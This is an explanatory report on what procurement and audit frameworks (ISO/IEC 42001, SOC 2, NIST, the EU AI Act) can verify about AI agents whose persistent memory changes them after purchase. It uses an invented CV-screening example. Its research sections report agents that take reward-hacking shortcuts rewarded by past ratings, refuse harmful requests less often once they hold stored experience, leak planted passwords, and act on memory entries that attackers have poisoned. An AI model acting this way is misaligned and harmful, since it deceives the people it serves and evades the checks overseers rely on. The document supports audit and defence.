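# What Procurement and Audit Standards Should Require of AI Agents with Persistent Memory

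## What is an agent with persistent memory, and what do buyers and auditors check?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out steps it has planned, such as searching a database or sending an email, with little human approval in between. Some agents also have persistent memory, meaning they store information in one session and read it in later ones. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisations already use agents for jobs including customer service, recruitment, clinical decision support and managing critical infrastructure.

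A buyer who wants to know whether an agent with persistent memory is safe and fit for its job will usually ask for test results, certificates, an auditor's report and any documents the law requires from the seller. Most of that evidence describes the agent on a particular date. The agent keeps changing after that date, often every working day, even if nobody installs an update.

The EU AI Act does not define "agent", so Nannini and colleagues describe agents by what they do: break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside software, run intermediate steps without asking, change things such as files and bookings, and adjust the plan to the results. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveyed eleven official and industry frameworks and found no widely adopted binding definition either. Osmond and Jego think this is a serious failing, because regulators who misunderstand how agents work will regulate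 the model and miss the instructions, permissions and surrounding code. Nannini and colleagues think the legislature left the term undefined deliberately. The Act covers any AI system that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and they read those words as including the accumulation of memory. Their reading is more useful to someone buying recruitment software, because the Act's main duties depend on what the software is for. But Osmond and Jego are right to look beyond the model, because that is where the change happens when memory changes an agent.

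### How the agent works

The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to a given input. In the usual design, the weights don't change during use, and the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Anything meant to influence a given step must fit into the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can process at once. The model runs inside ordinary software called the harness or scaffold. The harness assembles the context, carries out the tool calls that the model requests, and adds the results to the context, repeating this process until the task ends.

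An agent without a persistent store resets after each session. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that this simplifies the designer's job, because the agent is well behaved if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorised, regardless of what happened earlier. With a persistent store, a note from March can shape what the agent does in August, or even serve as its permission to do it, and someone who inspects only the August prompt may find nothing wrong.

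Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, writes the arrangement as two equations:

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

At step t the agent receives an input x, say a CV, and produces an action a. Here π is the model, θ its weights, g the current goals and M the contents of memory. R fetches from memory whatever seems relevant to the input. U then updates the memory with what happened, including outside feedback (o) and any reward-like signal (r). The weights have no time index because they don't change, but the same CV can get a different result in June than in January because M is different.

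Du writes that in a well-designed system, U adds entries but also summarises, merges duplicates, settles contradictions and deletes. So a memory write, meaning a single addition, edit or deletion in the store, can lose information as well as add it. Du imagines an agent told on its first day never to call the production database directly. That instruction is still in memory after one round of summarising but is gone by the third.

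Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of the Claude models, gives an example in which a user asks for help with a customer-service ticket. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to the prompt telling the model to check its memory before doing anything else. The model requests a listing of its memory directory, and the application, which Anthropic's customer runs, returns two file names, one for service guidelines and one for refund policies. The model requests the guidelines, receives them (the first rule is to address customers by their first name) and offers to draft a reply based on them. The model only requests these operations, while the customer's application executes them and holds the files. The customer is therefore well placed to log every write, if it chooses to.

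Designs also differ in how information is chosen for storage. Du distinguishes fixed rules (such as "summarise every so many turns"), the model's own choice through tool calls, and a policy that developers train by rewarding good memory management. An auditor can read a fixed rule, but the other two designs have none, so the auditor has to look at what the agent stored.

### One correction, from the recruiter to the ranking

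The following example, used throughout, is invented, as are its figures. An employer buys an agent that screens CVs, ranks applicants and stores the corrections that recruiters make to its rankings. After six months, the employer's records contain 300 change tickets and 40,000 memory writes. A change ticket is the IT department's record of a change that was proposed, tested and approved, such as a new link to the calendar system. None of the tickets concerns a memory write, though twenty of the writes teach the agent to mark down applicants with career gaps.

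In the second month, a recruiter moves an applicant from fourth place to nineteenth and types "two years out of work, no explanation". The agent stores the correction with the date and the vacancy. Over the next few weeks it stores several similar corrections, and a clean-up routine merges them into a general instruction to rank applicants with unexplained career gaps lower. Du gives a harmless example of this step, in which a user corrects a date format three times and the agent saves a standing preference for putting the day before the month.

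In the fourth month the employer advertises a different job. The harness searches the store for entries relevant to ranking and adds the one about gaps to the context window with the CVs. The model, whose weights have not changed since the day of purchase, ranks an applicant who spent eighteen months caring for a parent thirty-first, and the recruiter reads only the top ten.

Du warns that one bad write can pollute the memory store for many steps, since the agent's decisions determine what it writes next. Here the recruiters are part of that feedback loop, because they now see fewer applicants with gaps and so have fewer chances to move one back up.

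In the Stack Overflow podcast interview *Inside LinkedIn's cognitive memory agent for agentic personalization* (2026), LinkedIn researcher Praveen Bodigutla describes a hiring assistant with four layers of memory: the current conversation, a dated record of activities, a profile of the recruiter's preferences, and the way each recruiter makes trade-offs. The system can also pool preferences among recruiters at one company who hire for similar roles, so that a newcomer starts with the company's existing pattern. This saves the newcomer time, but it also means that one recruiter's habit can become a colleague's starting point. LinkedIn attaches citations to the preferences it infers so that users can see which actions led to them. A control for telling the system to forget a preference was still in development. InfoQ's *Designing Memory for AI Agents* (2026) adds that LinkedIn has people validate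 the output in recruiting. This is a safeguard, but a recruiter who approves a shortlist may not see which candidates were left off it.

In *Procedure Inference as Memory*, Bodigutla, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine how such a system gets from single decisions to a rule. They simulated 30 recruiters, each with five hiring projects, over 14 daily sessions. A model used the first five days to write short, plain-language procedures for interpreting a recruiter's choices. For instance, if a recruiter first archived candidates in the wrong place and later accepted some, the model might infer that location is flexible. The researchers scored each procedure by how often it predicted the recruiter's recorded decisions. The procedures cut conversational turns by up to 39% compared with having no memory, which gives them clear commercial appeal.

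The scoring method matters for the invented employer because a procedure that captures a recruiter's prejudice predicts that recruiter's decisions as well as one that captures a legitimate need. Bodigutla and colleagues did not test for prejudice. Their simulated recruiters cared about workplace type, location, skills, seniority and visa sponsorship, not career gaps. They do warn that wrong inferences can persist and influence later interactions. In a test of 20 cases, the version that learned its procedures through reinforcement learning (training by reward) declined to answer in only 60% of the cases with too little evidence to infer anything.

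### What can change after the purchase

A self-modification is any change an agent makes to its own memory, instructions, tools, code or weights. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) uses roughly the same categories and adds one for the architecture that connects them.

Stored facts and lessons change most often, and they are easy to mistake for mere data. Microsoft's *Remember, Retrieve, Revalidate-or Forget?* describes an agent that stored a project's due date, December 15, after a manager mentioned it once. The agent still gave that date a week after the official schedule had moved to November 18. Microsoft calls persistent memory both data and a "behavior-influencing configuration layer". The note about career gaps is stored as data but affects the agent's behavior as configuration does. IT departments require approval for configuration changes but not for data entry, so whether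 a memory write needs approval depends on which of the two it resembles.

An agent may also edit its instructions or its skills, which are reusable descriptions of how to do a task. In the CV example, it might rewrite its screening checklist to put "check employment dates" first. The checklist applies to every CV, whereas a stored note has an effect only when the search retrieves it.

New tools and code go further, because they can expand what the agent can do. Du cites Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft and saves each successful routine as a program it can run later. If a screening agent had written a script to calculate months out of work, it would have turned a vague preference into an exact filter.

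Updating the weights alters the model itself. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (2026) lists several methods that do this during use, including reinforcement learning, and distinguishes them from agents that keep the weights frozen and store what they have learned in the harness. An auditor can read a note but cannot read a changed weight in the same way. Some systems combine the two approaches. In one version of the LinkedIn simulation, training changed the weights of the model that wrote the procedures, while the model that applied them stayed frozen.

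*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks changes to an agent by how deeply they reach into its implementation. Memory, skills and tools are the shallowest, followed by the code that controls execution, and then the weights. This order is sensible for engineers but a poor guide to consequences, because twenty notes in memory can keep an applicant from getting an interview, while a weight update may have no noticeable effect.

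An agent can also change because its supplier swaps the underlying model. The memory store can survive the swap. Anthropic's memory tool, for example, works with every Claude model from version 4 onwards, and the files stay with the customer, so a new model can use notes that an older one wrote. Bodigutla and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and found comparable performance in most of their settings. The employer would still need to check whether the new model applies the note about career gaps more strictly than the old one did.

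Two customers can end up with different agents even if the model's weights are frozen. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) notes that developers can update everything around the model separately for each site, or even for each patient. A hospital can therefore learn less from a test of another hospital's copy than it could with ordinary software.

### The four frameworks

Four documents come up again and again when organisations buy or audit such systems, and they are four different kinds of thing.

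ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard. An organisation that adopts it sets up policies, objectives and processes for handling AI and keeps improving them. A certification body can then audit the organisation in two stages, issue a certificate and return for periodic surveillance audits, as the certifier DQS explains.

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for organisations of any size and sector. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and NIST is now revising it. NIST does not certify anyone against the framework, so a supplier that claims to follow it is describing its own practice.

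A SOC 2 report is an accountant's attestation about a company that provides a service to others. The US Department of Labor's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022) sets out the parts of the fuller "type 2" version. Management describes its system and asserts in writing that its controls were suitable and worked throughout a stated period. The accountant gives an opinion on both the description and the assertion, and reports the tests and their results. The controls concern security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. Only readers who know enough about the system, including prospective customers with that knowledge, may use the report.

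The EU AI Act follows the pattern of EU product-safety rules and places duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority in a professional activity. The Act lists CV screening as high-risk, the classification that carries its main safety duties. It is harder to determine how much a system may adapt before the law treats it as a new one.

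### Auditing procedures and testing products

An auditor of procedures examines how an organisation runs things, such as whether the employer has a rule for approving changes, whether someone is responsible for it, and whether staff followed it. Audits against ISO/IEC 42001 are of this kind. ISO (2023) describes the standard as a way to manage AI risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". A SOC 2 examination is closer to a product test because it covers a particular system, but it still examines the controls around that system. A product tester examines what the product does. For the CV agent, the tester might take forty CVs, make a copy of each with an eighteen-month gap, and compare the rankings.

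Either can pass while the other fails. A careless company may own an agent that ranks people fairly, and the hypothetical employer could have all 300 of its tickets in order. An auditor who samples the tickets will find nothing wrong, because the problem is in the writes. If the auditor also samples 100 of the 40,000 writes at random, the chance of drawing even one of the twenty about career gaps is about 5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take a sample of roughly 5,600, and the auditor would then have to notice that a short note about an unexplained gap was unusual.

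The paired CVs would expose the problem much faster if the tester ran them on the employer's copy with its memory in place. On the day of purchase, with the store empty, the same test would have shown no problem. That early result is the baseline, the tested and documented behaviour against which people compare later behaviour. An agent may take different steps each time it runs, but a tester can repeat the runs and compare how often an applicant loses a place because of gaps. Osmond and Jego therefore go too far when they argue that this variation means testing against a known baseline cannot work for agents at all. However, the employer cannot apply a result from the supplier's clean copy to its own agent after 40,000 writes.

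## How much does an agent's behaviour change as its memory grows?

In laboratory tests, agents often behave quite differently once they draw on stored experience, and many become less safe. A few stay the same or improve. The size of the change depends on the model, the design of the memory and what the agent has stored. Hardly anyone has published measurements from agents at work in real organisations.

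Behavioural drift is a lasting change in how a deployed agent acts, rather than random variation between runs. To show that memory caused the drift, researchers have to compare the agent with its baseline and rule out other explanations. Some of the studies below do this much better than others.

### Agents that refuse less often

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model. The agent completed three rounds of ordinary software repair tasks and recorded the strategies it used. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs, using tasks from the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without those strategies in its context.

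Without the strategies, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests, and the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that succeed, was 0.6%. With them, it refused 54.4% and the attack success rate was 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, the agent neither refused nor produced the requested output. Shao and colleagues describe the fall in refusals as 45%. The fall is 45 percentage points, which is also about 45% in relative terms because the initial refusal rate was close to 100%.

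Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with seven models in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*. Their agents collected experience only from harmless tasks. In a simulated household, for example, an agent practised on 269 harmless instructions and then faced 269 hazardous ones. The researchers filled some agents' memories beforehand and froze them. They let other agents' memories grow and repeated the safety test every 20 steps. The table shows the percentage of hazardous household instructions that the agents carried out successfully. The paper gives final rates for the growing memory for five of the seven models.

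| Model | No memory | Frozen memory | Growing memory | Longer prompt, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | 29.0 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30.1 | 39.0 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | 36.4 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | 28.6 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 20.1 | 27.9 | – | – |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.4 | 29.0 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

As memory grew, the rates rose early, then levelled off and did not return to their starting levels. A longer prompt alone might make a model behave worse, so the researchers also replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of about the same length (last column). The rates then stayed close to the original ones or fell.

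Zhao and colleagues also ran one agent, on Qwen3-32B, for more than 800 steps of web tasks. The success rate of attacks against it rose from about 52% to just over 55%. That is a small change on a test of 657 cases and weak evidence that agents keep getting worse indefinitely, though they see it as a continuing decline in safety.

The researchers' explanation is that the memory consists of examples of getting things done, with nothing about when to stop, so it pushes the agent towards acting. Retrieving more entries at a time made the agents less safe, although each entry was harmless. When the researchers let agents store refusals as well, attacks succeeded less often, but the agents began to turn down harmless work.

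Part of the effect is that the agents became more competent. In the household test, memory turned some safe responses into unsafe ones. Depending on the model, 18% to 39% of these cases arose mainly because the memory had helped the agent format its answer correctly. The agent had looked safe before partly because it had failed at the task.

### Good ratings that teach bad habits

The danger for the invented employer is that its CV-screening agent learns the wrong lesson from feedback, not that someone asks it for malicious code. Shao and colleagues tested a similar problem, which they call deployment-time reward hacking. During use, an agent learns a shortcut that has earned good ratings but works against the people it serves.

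In one study, researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of past actions and ratings followed by a new query. In one case, a medical agent whose history favoured reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. In another, a customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested because past refunds had received high ratings. Leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took shortcuts like these in more than 60% of cases. None of the models did so without the histories.

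Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with eleven newer models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. This technical report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, now in version 1.5, is unrelated to NIST's framework. Each cell gives the percentage of unsafe responses without memory and then with it.

| Model | Sales | Service | Medical | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
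| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| Qwen3-max | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 60 | 0 → 40 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 → 90 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 20 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | 70 → 90 | 10 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |
| GLM-4.7 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 40 |
| Grok-4 | 40 → 70 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 10 → 60 |
| Kimi-K2 | 60 → 80 | 0 → 90 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 40 |
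| Seed-OSS-36B | 50 → 80 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 80 | 0 → 50 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 50 → 100 | 0 → 100 | 0 → 70 | 0 → 30 |

The 40 cases are spread across four fields, so a ten-point change within one field is about one case. The researchers designed the histories to mislead the models, so the table shows how easily a misleading record can sway an agent, not how often agents acquire such records at work. Even so, ten of the eleven models gave unsafe answers in at least 90% of the customer-service cases, though almost none had done so without memory.

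Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every case in Liu and colleagues' test, but in Zhao and colleagues' household test, its rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% as its memory grew. Liu and colleagues used the version with extended reasoning, which may account for some of the difference. A buyer shouldn't treat a good result on one memory test as general clearance for the model.

The change can also come suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent on Qwen2.5-72B and gave it ten test queries after every ten rounds. The agent looked stable through round 50, and a tester who stopped there would have reported no problem, but by round 60 its safety had collapsed. Between those two tests, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and drawn the wrong conclusion from that rating.

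In Shao and colleagues' experiments, telling the model to treat memories as references instead of rules cut the average rate of unsafe shortcuts from 71.8% to 51.4%, and the coding agent's attack success rate from 20.6% to 13.1%. Liu and colleagues got mixed results from a similar prompt. GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% to 0% in sales but stayed at 100% in customer service, while Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS-36B got worse in sales. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth trying, but it offers too little protection to be a supplier's main safeguard.

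### Is the memory really to blame?

An agent may make more mistakes in June than in January because its work has become harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Remembering More, Risking More* when they gave an email agent 1,867 messages from the mailbox of an employee at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Violations accumulated over time, but they also did so for an agent with no memory, because the messages had become more sensitive as the company neared collapse.

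The researchers copied the agent's memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 queries against each copy, with writing to memory switched off. They attributed a violation to memory only if the agent answered the same query safely without memory and the unsafe content matched something in the stored memory. The employer could do the equivalent by running the same paired CVs against dated copies of its agent's memory.

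This test covered eight memory designs, using the Enron mail and invented correspondence for a medical practice and a university registrar. Violations generally increased as the store grew. In the invented settings, designs that searched widely through old material reached violation rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while a design that favoured recent entries mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. Rates on the Enron mail were lower, at about 5% to 15%. Shuffling the order of the material did not remove the trend, so the amount stored seems to matter more than the order.

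However, the reported rates are too high. The researchers chose queries that had already caused problems in a pilot run, and another language model judged the results. When a person checked a sample of its verdicts, they confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations it had attributed to memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors don't depend on how full the memory is, so they inflate the rates without creating the upward trend. That seems right, but 50% is not a sound estimate of the risk in an ordinary office.

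A further experiment needed no judge because the researchers searched the agents' output for dummy passwords they had planted. The passwords were on machines running OpenClaw or SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a user's own computer. Before each of 20 tasks, the researchers filled the memory with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of unrelated, harmless notes. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed passwords more often as the notes grew longer. Claude Opus 4.6 changed least and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 changed most. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% (two tasks) on OpenClaw and 30% (six tasks) on SecLaw, so the same model can carry a different risk in different software.

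*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could rewrite their own memory procedures, instructions or tools with copies that couldn't, using Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna on personal-assistant tasks. The self-modifying agents behaved unsafely in 316 of 720 tests and the fixed copies in none, but the researchers' software had kept rewording the tasks to find cases where only the self-modifying agent failed. Across all the wordings it tried, the self-modifying agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%) and the fixed copies in 833 of 3,435 (24%). This smaller gap is a better guide, though the search may have widened it too.

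Changes to memory procedures led to failures in 37% of the selected tests, and changes to tools or skills led to failures in 56%. Memory failures often occurred because an update had dropped the conditions under which a piece of information applied. The recruiter's correction about career gaps could easily lose its conditions in the same way. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related risk with skills, which is that an agent can complete a task unsafely, count it as a success and save the method for reuse.

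Random variation could explain some of the smaller differences. In Zhao and colleagues' 100-case browser test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 17 successful attacks to 22 with a growing memory, and a second run might have erased that gap. But in their experiments with a frozen memory, the attack rate rose for all seven models on all three benchmarks. Twenty-one increases out of 21 would be very unlikely if the changes were random, even allowing for the overlap between the tests. An employer with one agent doesn't have that many comparisons, so it needs repeated runs and a suitable statistical test.

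### Memory that helps, up to a point

Companies give agents memory to make them more useful, and it often does. In Das and colleagues' selected tests, the self-modifying agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed copies.

The benefit of memory may not last. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave a coding agent full control over its own memory while it worked through a stream of abstract puzzles. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 kept some of its gain, rising from 40% to 58% and then falling to 48%. GLM 5.2 doubled from 22% to 44% and then lost the entire gain, while DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%.

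Zhang and colleagues also checked whether chance could explain the decline. They ran the whole experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without memory. Average accuracy fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% after ten rounds of updates, with a standard deviation of about five points between runs. The agent with the updated memory failed 13 of the puzzles in all ten attempts.

The damage came from repeated rewriting. On a smaller set of 19 puzzles, GPT-5.4 had correct solutions to learn from at every step, yet its accuracy fell from 100% to 52.6% when it revised its lessons after each puzzle. Its accuracy stayed at 100% when it summarised all the solutions together. The rewritten lessons lost useful details and picked up rules that were too general. Agents that only kept records of past attempts often did as well as those that distilled lessons from them. The employer therefore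 has good reason to keep the recruiters' original corrections, whatever its clean-up routine produces from them.

Memory can improve safety as well. Liu and colleagues let OpenClaw agents spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where they could edit the file containing their own core instructions. The researchers then gave one agent's edited file to four models and tried 30 attacks on each. The attack success rate fell for all four, from 53% to 33% for Qwen3-32B and from 3% (a single attack) to zero for MiniMax-M2.1. More than a third of the most popular posts on the site dealt with safety or attacks, so the agents had read a lot of security advice and might have learned something else on a different forum.

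Screening proposed updates before an agent may save them also helps. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) reports performance gains of roughly 9% to 12% with this method, and a harmful-update rate of 2.5% to 4.5%. Checking each proposed update usually took 20 to 40 calls to a verifier. These are good results for a benchmark, but a 2.5% rate across the employer's 40,000 memory writes would still mean 1,000 harmful ones.

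### The Agent Stability Index

A buyer might prefer a single number that falls when an agent drifts. Rath (2026), in *Agent Drift*, proposes one, the Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures in four groups:

ASI = 0.30 C + 0.25 T + 0.25 I + 0.20 B

Each letter stands for the average of three measures, scaled so that 1 means perfect stability.

- C covers the agent's responses: whether it answers equivalent inputs alike, whether it reasons in similar steps, and whether its confidence matches its accuracy.
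- T covers which tools it uses, in what order and with what settings.
- I covers cooperation between agents: how often they agree, how many messages a handover takes, and whether each keeps to its role.
- B covers the length of outputs, new kinds of error, and how often people have to step in.

The first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. Rath then calculates the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

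In Rath's simulation of 847 workflows, modelled on GPT-4 and older Claude models, drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. Drifting systems completed 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for stable ones. These figures are projections and give little evidence of how often current agents drift.

The weights cause a practical problem too. Suppose an agent's responses change so much that C drops to 0.2 while everything else stays at 1. The index is then 0.06 + 0.70 = 0.76, which does not trigger an alarm. A quarter of the score measures cooperation between agents, which is irrelevant to an employer with only one. None of the twelve measures would directly show that applicants with career gaps had moved down the ranking. Recruiters would rarely see those applicants, so the agent might even look stable.

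Rath also reports that simulated systems with explicit long-term memory kept 21% more of their stability than those relying on conversation history alone. This is compatible with the safety experiments, because an agent can apply a bad rule consistently. The index may help buyers decide when to investigate, provided they also look at the separate measures and add some that fit the agent's job.

### False memories planted by outsiders

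An agent's behaviour can also change because an attacker corrupts its memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers, including several on such attacks. In a 2025 study called MINJA, 98.2% of attempts to plant a false entry in memory succeeded. That figure is not a rate of successful sabotage, because an agent would still have to retrieve a false entry and act on it to do harm. Other researchers found that planted entries could redirect an agent in later, different tasks.

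A CV-screening agent reads text from strangers all day, so the employer has a practical reason to worry about attacks planted in one session that take effect in another. Chu found no benchmark that tests for these attacks, so a buyer can ask a supplier how it tests for them but may have no standard score to ask for.

### Evidence from agents at work

Field data are scarce, but *Memory as Infrastructure* (2026) records memory failures over months of real software development with AI assistance. It describes summaries that lost the connections between parts of a long project, and memory systems that stopped working properly while people went on trusting them. This is valuable evidence that memory fails in ordinary use, but it comes from software development and gives no rate that a buyer could apply to recruitment.

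The agent that answered the real Enron messages was part of an experiment, and the agents on Moltbook, a live site, had no employer or customers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that the research on memory risks does not establish how common they are in deployed systems. Records of rolling back deployed agents would be one way to measure this, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) notes that such records are not yet routine.

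Newer models still have the problem. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro took harmful shortcuts in early 2026, as their predecessors had in 2025, and GPT-5.5 lost accuracy as it revised its memory. But the models vary widely, and none of these experiments used the strongest ones on sale at the end of 2026. The experiments also didn't measure whether an agent had become unfair to job applicants, so the employer would still need to run its own test with paired CVs.

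## What does ISO/IEC 42001 certification say about an agent that changes after the audit?

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that an organisation runs a system for managing its AI, but it doesn't show how a particular agent behaves. Some of the standard's requirements can cover an agent's memory, and some of those apply even when nobody has proposed a change. But the organisation decides how often to check and which changes are big enough to matter, so two certified companies may treat memory very differently.

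### How certification works

An organisation first sets out in writing the scope of its management system, which may cover the whole company or only part of it. It then assesses its AI risks, chooses controls to deal with them and compares its choices with the 38 reference controls in the standard's Annex A. It records the result in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls and gives reasons for including or excluding controls. *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), which reprints ISO/IEC 42001 without changes, makes no Annex A control compulsory for everyone. A company may leave one out if its risk assessment shows no need for it.

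The certifier then carries out the two-stage audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets general rules for certifiers of every kind of management system, and ISO (2025) describes ISO/IEC 42006 as building on it for AI. Under the general rules, the certifier returns for surveillance audits in the first and second years and for a renewal audit in the third, before the certificate expires. At its current rate, the invented employer's agent would make about 80,000 memory writes between annual visits.

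ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), requires each auditor to have at least four years' full-time experience in IT or data protection and at least one year of work related to AI. The audit team must know all the Annex A controls and be able to trace signs of serious harm to people back to the relevant parts of the client's management system. For the CV-screening agent, that would probably lead the team to a missing monitoring procedure, but someone else would still have to find the notes about career gaps.

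Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold any records as confidential. If the certifier cannot do a proper audit without them, the audit has to wait until the client grants access. This rule could matter a great deal for agents with persistent memory. Their memory store may contain applicants' personal details and recruiters' blunt remarks about them, so an employer might prefer to show the auditor only its change tickets.

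The certificate must name the version of the statement of applicability that the auditor used. A buyer should ask for that version and check its date, because the auditor may never have considered persistent memory that the supplier added later. The certificate must also state that it does not authorise the company to label products, processes or services. A company that wants a mark on the agent itself needs a separate product certification scheme, though ISO/IEC 42006 allows such a scheme to reuse the management-system certificate.

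### Which changes call for a new assessment?

Four clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 deal directly with change. The table applies them to the career-gap instruction that the CV agent derived from recruiters' corrections.

| Clause | What the organisation must do | Does the career-gap instruction trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| 6.3 | Plan changes to the management system | No, because the instruction changes the agent |
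| 8.1 | Control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones | Yes, on a broad reading |
| 8.2 | Assess risks at planned intervals, or when significant changes "are proposed or occur" | Yes, if the employer considers it significant |
| 8.4 | Assess impacts on people at planned intervals, or when someone proposes a significant change | Only at the next planned interval |

Under ISO/IEC 42001, a change triggers an impact assessment only if someone proposes it, but a risk assessment can also become due because a change has already happened. The difference may be no more than clumsy drafting, since clause 8.4, on impact assessments, uses the odd phrase "proposed to occur" where clause 8.2, on risk assessments, has "proposed or occur".

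The wording of clause 8.4 still matters, because the impact assessment is where an organisation looks most closely at the people its AI affects. Nobody proposed the career-gap instruction. If the employer assesses impact at purchase and then once a year, an instruction that appears in the third month could affect applicants for nine months before the next assessment. If the supplier swapped the underlying model, somebody would have to propose the change, and clause 8.4 would apply straight away.

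An employer that notices a significant change can get around this problem by repeating the impact assessment when it reassesses the risks under clause 8.2. Under clause 6.1.2 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, a risk assessment must also consider consequences for individuals and society, and the organisation can use an impact assessment to do so.

Clause 8.1 is hard for the employer to avoid. If the employer says that memory writes are planned, since it bought an agent that learns, it has to control them. If it says that it never intended the agent to learn a rule about career gaps, it has to review the consequences. Its best defence would be that the clause covers changes to the organisation's processes, not to the contents of a memory store. An auditor could accept this narrower reading, because the rest of the clause is mostly about processes.

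The more serious weakness is that ISO/IEC 42001 sets no threshold for a "significant" change and has no rule for adding up small ones. The agent makes about 220 memory writes a day, and none of the twenty about career gaps would look significant on its own. An employer could not carry out a risk assessment for every write, so it needs monitoring to detect their combined effect.

### The controls that reach memory

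The standard's introduction says that AI systems which learn continuously "change their behaviour during use" and need special consideration. The guidance in Annex B is less helpful for agents with persistent memory. It describes continuous learning as further training on data from live operation, but the CV agent's weights never change. It also says that performance can change without continuous learning, usually because the incoming data have changed, and that monitoring can show when the model needs retraining. But the CV agent's performance could change even if the CVs were just like those it received in January, and the employer would fix the problem by deleting a note rather than retraining the model.

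The controls use broader language than the guidance. Control A.6.2.6 calls on an organisation to define what the ongoing operation of its AI requires, including performance monitoring. The guidance mentions success rates, error rates and compliance with the law, but the organisation selects its own measures. If the employer tracks how often recruiters accept the agent's rankings, the career-gap instruction could make the results look better, because the agent has learned to agree with its users.

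Clause 6.2 gives an auditor some leverage because it requires an organisation to set objectives for its AI, monitor them and make them measurable where practicable. The guidance suggests fairness as one objective. An employer that adopts it should expect an auditor to ask how it measures fairness, and recruiter satisfaction would be a poor measure.

An organisation that adopts control A.6.2.8 must keep event logs at least while the system is in use. The suggested contents include the time of each use, the data that the system worked on and any outputs outside its intended range. An employer could log all of this without recording which stored notes influenced a ranking. Moving a carer from tenth place to thirty-first wouldn't count as an output outside the intended range, because both are valid positions in the ranking.

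The control on data provenance, A.7.5, fits memory best. Provenance is the record of where a stored item came from, who or what wrote it, and when. The control requires a process for recording the provenance of data used in an AI system throughout the life of both the data and the system. According to the guidance, the record can cover the creation, updating and "abstraction" of data. Merging several corrections into one general instruction is a case of abstraction. If the employer applied this control to the memory store, an auditor could pick the career-gap instruction and ask to see the corrections that produced it.

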